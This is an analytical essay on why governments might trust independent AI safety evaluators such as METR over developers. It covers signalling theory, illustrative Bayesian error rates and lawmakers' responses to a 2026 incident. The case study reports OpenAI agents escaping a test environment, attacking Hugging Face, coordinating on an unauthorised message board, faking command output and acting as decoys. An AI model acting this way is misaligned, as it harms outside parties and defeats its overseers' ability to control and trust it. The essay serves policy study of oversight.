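# Independence and neutrality as the source of AI safety non-profits' credibility with governments

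## What does it mean for an AI safety non-profit to be independent?

AI safety non-profits are charities and research institutes that study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and publish their findings for governments and the public. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian organisation whose president testified before the US Senate in September 2026.

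A common argument for funding AI safety non-profits is that governments can trust their evidence more than a company's tests of its own model, because the company has a large commercial stake in the results and the non-profit has none. Much of this argument depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in several senses. A non-profit can be independent in one sense but not in another.

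### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do unasked, or how well the developer's safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out the main methods. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wrote it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

Automated question sets are the quickest method. The tester puts questions to the model, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In an agent evaluation, the tester connects the model to software tools and has it work through a multi-step task, such as breaking into a target computer to find a hidden string of text. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers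 test whether people do better at a task with the AI system than with other tools, such as an internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, and UK AISI reserved them for cases where quicker tests had produced worrying results.

In 2024 Time described how METR tested whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. To give the model a better chance of succeeding, the researchers looked for the prompts that drew out its best performance, gave it tools, and trained it further on component skills such as searching through large numbers of files. If the model still made no progress, they could be fairly confident that it would fail after release, even if its developer made it slightly more powerful.

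A model's failure to do something dangerous in a test is weak evidence that it can't, unless the tester tried hard to make it succeed. A tester who stops after a few weak prompts will also report that the model failed, and readers of the report may not be able to tell how hard the tester tried. UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the ceiling of a model's abilities, and it thought the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Much of the result therefore depends on choices readers can't see, about which dangers to look for and how hard to push. A tester who would gain from a reassuring result could use those choices to get one without falsifying anything.

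### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models and report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model. Governments also test models, through UK AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, a Commerce Department centre called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, though UK AISI also uses the phrase for government bodies. Not all third-party evaluators are non-profits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic was working in October 2026 with METR, with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and with Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

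Beth Barnes, who started METR, came from the staff of an AI developer. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and began the work that year as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit led by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the Center, and in December it became a separate non-profit under its present name.

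Some people took METR for an auditor because its testers had seen GPT-4 and Claude before release. METR said in 2024 that it had audited neither model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release. Its testers also had too little access for a proper evaluation. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version.

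METR now sums up its job as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In a longer description, it calls itself a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It still does not call itself an auditor there, though its work has moved a good way towards auditing. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced regular assessments, made in partnership with AI companies, of whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. During 2026 it reviewed chapters of Anthropic's risk reports, and by October it had six evaluators embedded at Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's.

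Five other organisations come up repeatedly in arguments about outside evidence:

- Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 under the sponsorship of the charity Rethink Priorities, looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developer or working covertly against it.
- Transluce, which launched as a non-profit in 2024, builds open tools for examining how models behave. It was among the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The others were Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a venture-backed company that studies the inner workings of models.
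- Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, works on ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if the system is trying to.
- Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, collects data on the growth of AI and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.
- RAND, a non-profit since 1948, is much the oldest and largest of the five. It lives mainly on research contracts with the US government, and AI is one of its many subjects.

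A non-profit may not distribute its surplus to owners, which removes one motive for pleasing a customer. But an official cannot tell from non-profit status who pays for the work or where the staff used to work.

### How the evidence reaches officials

The system card is the oldest route for publishing an outside tester's results, but the developer writes it and decides how much space, if any, to give them.

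Third-party evaluators also publish their own findings. METR published summaries of the tests it ran before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. METR and Redwood then investigated what the agents had done, Business Standard reported. METR later called for independent investigations of the worst such episodes. By then it had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

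Some evidence goes directly to governments. METR has a contract to help the European Commission's AI Office with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. It has also answered public consultations, in which an agency invites comment on a draft rule or plan. Between 2023 and 2025, it submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US AI Safety Institute, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

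On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also asked for government and companies to publish more about what the models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong, and several senators backed him, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Painter both supplied evidence and recommended a policy, which is normal at a Senate hearing but is one reason to distinguish independence from neutrality.

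### The claim for outside evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute wrote that third-party evaluations "will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of ...". It applied this to choosing which risks to test for as well as to the testing itself. METR argues that people need but lack evidence-based early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing about risk. Both, it says, depend on visibility into AI development and on independent institutions able to analyse what they see. METR also credits its independent funding with helping to keep its research accurate.

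A developer gains from releasing a model soon and from a reputation for safety, so it has reason to test lightly, avoid looking into awkward dangers and describe the results favourably. It can do all of this without lying. An official cannot easily check its claims, because the model and its training records belong to the company. An evaluator with no stake in the release lacks these incentives, so the official should lean towards the evaluator when it disagrees with the company. When they agree, the evaluator's findings give the company's claim support that the company could not have supplied itself.

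This argument is good but limited. It also applies to government institutes, which have no commercial stake either, and UK AISI pointed out that state testers can draw on national security expertise that outsiders lack. An evaluator with no reason to distort the truth may still miss it because it lacks skill, time or access to the model. UK AISI and METR, which make the argument, are both evaluators and benefit if people believe it.

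### Independence, neutrality and appearances

Independence is freedom from money, ties or control that could change what an evaluator examines, finds or publishes. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or other tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Neutrality, by contrast, means having no side in the policy dispute that the evidence will be used to settle.

An organisation can be independent without being neutral. In March 2025 the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan and invited comments. METR's *ai action plan comment* advised the government to "prepare and consider" several interventions, as circumstances might warrant, including making developers report training runs above a certain scale and requiring external oversight of their safety plans. Even if no company or donor prompted that advice, it places METR, however cautiously, on one side of an argument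 about regulation. An official who opposes such rules could accept every number METR publishes and still regard it as a party to the dispute.

Barnes told Time that she left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also expected to be more comfortable and more effective advocating for safety practices from outside. An organisation can do both, but it has to persuade its audience that its advocacy doesn't influence its evaluations.

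An evaluator is independent in fact if it is free of bias, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe that it is. UK AISI referred to both when it wrote that outside testing removes "real or perceived conflicts or biases". Officials mostly have to rely on appearances, because they can check a researcher's donors and former jobs but cannot directly observe whether the researcher's judgement is biased. They may therefore stop listening to an honest evaluator because of ties that never affected its work, and keep listening to a biased one whose donors raise no concerns.

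An evaluator can depend on others in at least five ways.

1. Funders. A donor who may or may not renew a grant has some influence over which projects begin, even if the donor never mentions a result. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.
2. Staff networks. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of specialists, so a tester may be judging former colleagues or a future employer.
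3. Shared beliefs. METR's account of its mission includes the view that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people are. A group that starts from there will test for loss of control first, and may never get round to, say, discrimination in hiring.
4. A policy cause. An evaluator that wants a particular law has a reason to prefer findings that help to pass it.
5. Company access. The developer holds the model. Experts have worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and both companies had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both disputed parts of that account.

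Money, staff ties and access all affect a non-profit's independence, while commitment to a policy cause affects its neutrality. Shared beliefs are harder to classify. A researcher's sincere opinion doesn't give anyone control over her, but it can determine what she studies, just as a grant can.

When critics mention shared beliefs, they usually mean effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. Its members support causes such as malaria prevention, animal welfare and reducing risks from AI, and the movement has been a large source of money and staff for AI safety work. Its best-known grant-maker in the field is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

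METR shows how an organisation can pass one test of independence and fail another. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed giving it a central role in the outside supervision of advanced AI. *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an article on the Argentine news site El Destape, examined its connections. METR passes the test of direct payment, since it takes no money from Anthropic. It does less well on staff networks and access, because it employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and needs the companies' models to do its work. Some of its main funders also have links to effective altruism. El Destape identified no METR findings that these ties had altered. The ties make METR look less independent, but they leave open whether it is independent in fact.

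## Why would a government believe an outsider over the company?

An official who reads that a company considers its new model safe has to decide how much to believe the company. The company knows more about the model than she does and wants her to allow the release. Economists have a well-developed theory of advice from someone who knows more than the listener and has different interests.

### Why a company's reassurance is weak evidence

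*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends her a message about it. She then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for any message, and the receiver can't check it, but she knows what the sender wants and allows for that. The paper showed that a sender whose interests differ from hers won't report exactly what it knows. It divides the range of possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their preferences grow closer.

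Suppose an AI model's danger runs from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely, and the official wants the strictness of her rules to match the danger. The company always prefers rules 10 points laxer. If she took exact figures at face value, a company with a model at 50 would report 40. She would expect this and add 10, so the company would report an even lower figure, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

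The company can still credibly make two vague reports. It reports "low" for any danger level up to 70 and "high" for anything above, and the official sets strictness at the middle of the band, 35 or 85. If the model's danger level is 75, the company would like strictness of 65. Reporting "high" gets it 85, which is 20 points too strict, while reporting "low" gets it 35, which is 30 points too lax even for the company, since a disaster would hurt it too. So it honestly reports "high". But "low" covers seven-tenths of the scale, and an official who hears it learns only that the danger isn't in the top 30 points. If the company wanted rules 25 points laxer than the official did, rather than 10, she could learn nothing from its reports.

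In this model the sender can say whatever it likes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. The official does much better when companies can't lie. The company with the best test results publishes proof of them, which makes her suspicious of the companies that stay silent. The next best company then publishes too, and so on until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. This process breaks down if she doesn't know which tests a company ran, because a silent company might have no result to hide.

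Developers' safety claims fall somewhere between these two cases. Others may be able to reproduce a published score after release, but an official can't easily confirm how hard the company tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. When an outside evaluator repeats the work, the official no longer has to rely only on the company's word.

### Do readers discount a source they distrust?

These models assume that officials reason perfectly, which real officials don't do. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how ordinary readers treat a source they distrust. They gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on current controversies and varied the named source of each article between students. They attributed one article, on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer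 or Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda.

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly after a trusted one and 81.5% after a distrusted one. But their opinions shifted towards the article's conclusion more often when they trusted the source, in 23.0% of cases compared with 6.6% when they didn't, after subtracting shifts in the opposite direction. On the submarine question, the net shift was 36% when the source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was Pravda.

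Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, so the total shift was about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, and they suspected that a reminder would make the students give less weight to the distrusted sources again. If officials are similar, a company's reassurance could gain influence as they forget where they read it.

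The main analysis included only 61 students, who read the articles because a guest lecturer asked them to. Oppenheimer also both knew far more physics than Pravda's editors and had less reason to mislead American readers, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

People who care about a question may pay less attention to who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that readers who expected to discuss a topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and that liking the communicator made no difference. An official with a decision to make resembles those readers. But a communicator's likability is different from their stake in the answer, and the official can weigh a company's arguments only if she can check the facts behind them.

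*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that when people can't check research themselves, they judge its credibility "by proxy". They look at how the researchers did the work, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. They tend to discount results if they think interests determined them. The paper examines how research reached decision makers in water management, agriculture, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. For an official reading about AI, an evaluator's independence is one such proxy.

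Cash and colleagues argue that evidence must be salient and legitimate as well as credible to influence policy. Salient evidence is relevant to a choice the official faces, and legitimate evidence comes from a process that people see as fair and as taking their concerns into account. If evidence falls below a minimum on any of the three, officials are likely to ignore it however well it does on the others. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had asked questions that didn't interest them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the panel included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

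The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the more cautious claim that efforts to use science are more likely to work when they improve all three qualities together. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. Case studies can't show how much each quality contributes, and *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (Heink, Marquard and colleagues, 2015) criticizes the concepts as "hazy" and as having a variety of meanings.

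Even an honest evaluator such as METR could measure the risk of losing control of AI systems accurately and still have little influence on a minister who is concerned with fraud. METR could work closely with her office to choose better questions, but Cash and colleagues warn that such closeness can make research look political, which would damage METR's credibility.

### How much should a report change an official's mind?

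Bayes' rule shows how much a reassurance should raise a government's confidence that a model is safe. It requires knowing how often the source says "safe" when a model is safe and how often it says "safe" when the model isn't. The higher the first rate is relative to the second, the more the government's confidence should rise. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for a real company or evaluator.

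In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe, so before anyone reports, an official is 70% confident that any one of them is safe. The company calls 98% of the safe models safe (686) and 60% of the unsafe ones safe (180). Of the 866 models it has cleared, 79% are safe. Its reassurance raises the official's confidence by only nine points because it would have said the same about most of the unsafe models.

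An independent evaluator clears about 90% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones. Of 700 safe models and 300 unsafe ones, it clears 630 and 45, so its approval raises an official's confidence that a model is safe from 70% to 93%. The evaluator wrongly fails more safe models than the company does, but its approval is stronger evidence of safety because it rarely clears an unsafe model.

If the same evaluator has poor access, for example a few days with a version of the model that it can't train further, it is as honest as before but misses dangers it would otherwise have found. It now calls about 45% of the unsafe models safe, so her confidence after a reassurance is only 82%. Independence without good access raises her confidence three percentage points above what the company's word would give her, and good access would add another eleven.

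| Source | Says "safe" when the model is safe | Says "safe" when it is unsafe | Chance that it is safe, after "safe" | Chance that it is unsafe, after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 98% | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Independent evaluator | 90% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Independent evaluator with poor access | 90% | 45% | 82% | 70% |
| Evaluator inclined to alarm | 60% | 5% | 97% | 50% |

If the company says "safe" and the independent evaluator with good access says "unsafe", the chance that the model is unsafe is about 69%, so the official should lean towards the evaluator. If both say "safe", the chance that it is safe is about 96%. Both figures assume that the company's and the evaluator's errors are independent. An evaluator who merely reruns the company's tests may miss whatever the company missed, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

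The example involves two kinds of trust: trust in a source's motives, meaning the belief that it will report what it finds, and trust in its competence, meaning the belief that it would find the danger if there were one. The company may have excellent testers and still deserve little trust in its motives. The evaluator deserves full trust in its motives but not much in its results, because it has poor access. An official who asks only whether an evaluator is independent has checked its motives but not its competence.

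In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) include competence in their definition of independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and publish what they find, but they must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. In a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record doesn't show that Kenya ran any models. An institute that can't run the models has to rely on others to do it, although, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the record doesn't prove that Kenya couldn't have repeated the evaluation alone.

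In practice, the official doesn't know anyone's error rates. She rarely learns whether a cleared model was safe, so evaluators build a track record slowly. Until they have one, she has to judge them by appearances.

### When a company says its own model is dangerous

The last column of the table shows that an official should be about 90% confident that a model is unsafe when the company says so, and 78% confident when the independent evaluator does. The company calls about 120 of the 300 unsafe models unsafe but only 14 of the 700 safe ones, because it does not want to condemn a product it could sell. The evaluator calls about 255 of the unsafe models and 70 of the safe ones unsafe. The company's warning is better evidence because it is an admission against interest.

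American courts rely on similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lists exceptions for people who can't testify, including one for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it to be true.

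*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the same idea to foreign policy, using a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert. Myers argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert's analysis also implies that a rational decision maker should sometimes favour sources that share her own leanings.

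The worked example shows how that could be rational. Suppose an official will block a release only if she is at least 85% sure the model is dangerous. The independent evaluator's warning would make her only 78% sure, so it wouldn't change her decision by itself, but the company's would. Another official will permit a release only if she is at least 90% sure the model is safe. The evaluator's reassurance is enough for her, but the company's isn't. A government that allows release by default may therefore have less use for an outside evaluator than one that expects developers to prove safety, even if both consider the evaluator equally honest.

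It would still be a mistake for a government to wait for companies to report that their own models are unsafe, because in the example the company clears 180 of the 300 unsafe models and the independent evaluator clears only 45. The company's warnings are also strong evidence only if giving them is against its interests. A developer might gain from calling its model dangerous, because that advertises the model's power or supports rules that would burden smaller rivals. If the company said "unsafe" about 20% of its safe models instead of 2%, the official could be only 46% confident that a model it warned about was dangerous.

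### An evaluator can have a stake in a belief

The company's stake is mostly money, but Crawford and Sobel's model applies whenever the sender wants the receiver to act differently from how the receiver would choose to act with the same information. A researcher who sincerely thinks governments are too relaxed about AI may have the same kind of reason to shade her report, but in the opposite direction, even if nobody is paying her.

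The bottom row of the table describes an evaluator inclined to alarm. It calls 95% of unsafe models unsafe, but also 40% of safe ones. When it warns the official, she should be only about 50% confident that the model is unsafe. When it calls a model safe, she can be about 97% confident that it is, because the evaluator clears only 15 of the 300 unsafe models. That is higher than the 93% for the unbiased evaluator, for the same reason that a company's confession is so persuasive.

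Critics who accuse AI safety groups of ideological bias are in effect putting them in this row. If the critics are right, officials should discount the groups' warnings and give their reassurances extra weight. Even then, a warning would raise officials' estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to about 50%, which could justify a closer look.

Some false alarms have an innocent explanation, though. An evaluator may call anything doubtful "unsafe" because it thinks missing a catastrophe is much worse than delaying a harmless product. An official who weighs those two errors differently will find its verdicts hard to use. The evaluator can help by publishing what it measured, how it did so and how uncertain the results are, so that the official can apply her own standard.

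### Developers know their own systems best

Companies have a serious objection to this, which is that they built the models, have the training records, and employ many of the best specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points to internal teams' "deep knowledge of their systems" and says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, worry more about companies' conflicts of interest, but they agree that much of the expertise and data lies in the private sector.

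All of this is true of what companies know, but an official has to act on what they report. In the worked example, the company calls 60% of unsafe models safe, and a company with perfect knowledge could do the same. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the exact truth but tells the receiver only which range it falls in.

Outsiders also catch honest mistakes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's own guidance, assessors who repeat a developer's tests often find coding errors, flawed scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Some dangers are also outside a developer's expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, may require classified data that the developer's staff aren't allowed to see.

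The objection is strongest when evaluators have poor access. In the worked example, their reassurance is then worth only slightly more than the company's, and it would have been worth less if they had missed a few more dangers. Evaluators should therefore have more of the company's knowledge, through its staff and records, while keeping control over their conclusions. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are an attempt at this, although the company still decides whether to let them in.

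More access can also give evaluators a bad incentive. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator who depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to please them, and researchers have studied this problem directly in experiments on who pays auditors. Where both companies and outside organisations have such incentives, Thurnherr and colleagues would give publicly accountable government bodies a larger role, though they warn that this might be costly. A government that could afford enough good testers of its own would have less reason to rely on even an independent non-profit.

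## Do governments in fact give non-profit evidence more weight?

Governments hire AI safety non-profits, call them as witnesses and quote their findings. It is harder to show that governments give this evidence more weight than a company's, because an official can use a report without trusting it. She may quote it because it supports something she already wanted to do, or because nobody else has looked into the question. Even if she trusts it, the reason may be the non-profit's skill rather than its independence.

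The most useful evidence would come from officials who had a company's report and a non-profit's report on the same event and had to decide how much to believe each. American lawmakers were roughly in that position after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Contracts between governments and non-profits are more common, but they are weaker evidence of what officials believe.

### Contracts and partnerships

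METR has a contract with the European AI Office, counts UK AISI as both a funder and a partner, and belongs to the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its public description of these arrangements gives no dates or sums, except that the European contract is a small part of its income. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for use by others including "at least one government unit", according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A government that runs Hawk gets its own results, so it has to trust METR's competence but has little need to trust its motives.

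In 2025 the European Commission planned a €9,080,000 tender, in six lots, for help monitoring compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on LessWrong, put the loss-of-control lot at €1.8 million. METR's contract is also on loss of control, but METR doesn't identify it as that lot.

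A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won the weapons lot. It will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, announced in February that this was its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the American testing centre then called CAISI. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced the same month that it would work for the AI Office on sociotechnical risks (*AI safety project work*, 2026).

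The AI Office bought help from a consultancy as well as from non-profits, so it evidently wanted expertise and didn't insist on non-profit status. It had good reason to want expertise, because its safety unit has a little over 40 people to cover all these risks, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

British officials must give a legal ground when they award a contract without advertising it. In October 2025 they hired SaferAI, a group based in Paris, to review UK AISI's own risk assessment methods for about £64,000, the price listed in Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice on the government's procurement site. In the award notice on Find a Tender, officials recorded a single bid and cited an "absence of competition for technical reasons". They gave the same ground in August 2024 for a contract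 with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, stating in that Find a Tender notice that nobody else could supply the services. According to Stotles' *International Resource*, the buyer wanted a technical specialist able to recruit the necessary experts for the £720,000 contract under which Mila delivers the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report.

In each case the stated reason was skill or scarcity. But the wording comes from procurement law, which allows officials to skip a competition only on certain grounds. An official who chose SaferAI because she wanted an outsider to check UK AISI's work might have had to give the same reason.

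Most of these contracts are also for methods, reviews or advice, and don't require the government to decide whether a company has told the truth. FAR.AI's consortium may be an exception because it will assess models as well as design tests, so the AI Office could have to choose between the consortium's findings and a developer's.

### Who cited whom after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. Within days, without waiting for an outside investigation, six House members from both parties proposed a bill to make developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

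Others followed in August. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) announced that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing. The next day a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), citing articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. Their letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) relied on the two companies' disclosures and an article in Politico. It also drew on UK AISI, which had reported on 4 August that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services.

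So American officials acted on OpenAI's own disclosure, with help from journalists and a foreign government's testers, before any non-profit had reported. The disclosure went against the company's interests, and officials had no reason to think it was exaggerated. But they didn't treat it as complete. The House members who wrote the bill wanted outside auditors, and the other officials wanted more information.

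OpenAI published a detailed report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood published their findings. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI, and that METR took no payment for the work. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had at some point made it look as if they had run different commands, though METR considered this small in scale.

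Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September and drew on both reports. He cited METR's findings on how many agents took part and how they coordinated. His most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue, but METR had not determined when OpenAI found out.

The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) pointed out that the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI had reported that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that evaluations resumed in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley wrote that he was opening the investigation in response to the company's findings. He relied most on the parts of OpenAI's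 report that were most damaging to the company.

Hawley wrote that the outside investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it, and he accused OpenAI of not giving them more details and resources (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The investigators had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Hawley also demanded the agreements that governed the work of OpenAI's outside auditors.

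Casar (2026) was harsher in a second letter, dated 2 September. OpenAI had answered his questions partly by pointing him to the work of METR and Redwood. He replied that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the records. He added that the investigators themselves couldn't rule out errors in their analysis, which they had done partly with AI. Yet he used their figures of 1,200 and 700 agents to argue that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested, and he took one of his unanswered questions from METR's list of open questions.

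The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) treated the investigators more as people OpenAI had obstructed than as people it had invited in. He first cited METR's report, for its finding that some agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested. He also cited other researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. They seem to have found the posts without OpenAI's help, in material outside the scope of METR's investigation.

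Accounts of that scope differ. Casar said it ran from 26 June to 13 July, while MeriTalk reported that METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Either way, the investigators did not cover the agents' use of message boards in May or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

These letters are some evidence that officials care about independence, because Casar and Blumenthal both objected to OpenAI's control over who investigated and what the investigators could see. Neither mentioned METR's donors or the fact that METR had taken no money from OpenAI. An advocate of non-profit funding might have expected that to count for more.

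The letters are weaker evidence that officials believe non-profits over companies. METR and OpenAI mostly described different parts of the incident, and none of the three lawmakers had to choose between contradictory claims. They also had no other outsider to quote who had studied the agents' transcripts inside OpenAI. If the company had let in a consulting firm instead, the lawmakers might well have quoted that firm.

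Other senators wanted different experts. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with a researcher who had investigated the attack. Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models themselves, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Several of these politicians wanted stricter rules regardless of what METR found, and its findings helped their case. Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban "superintelligent AI", with Casar as its sponsor in the House, and Blumenthal used his letter to promote his own bill on mandatory audits. A harder test is whether the findings influence officials who would rather not regulate, such as those running the White House in 2026.

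### The White House and its Accord

Curi (2026) reported on 18 September, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some White House officials and some AI executives thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Curi did not name the officials or say how many there were. Critics had singled out people at METR over their ties to the companies and to effective altruism. For instance, one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR answered that it takes no funding from the companies that build the most advanced models, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

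This objection seems to support the argument for independent evaluators, since the officials accepted that an evaluator should be independent of the companies and doubted only that these evaluators were. But the White House also favoured letting the industry police itself, and one official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they wanted. If ties to a company make an evaluator suspect, the company's own staff should be even more suspect. The officials who distrusted the evaluators may not have been the ones who trusted the companies, but if they were, independence can't have been their main concern.

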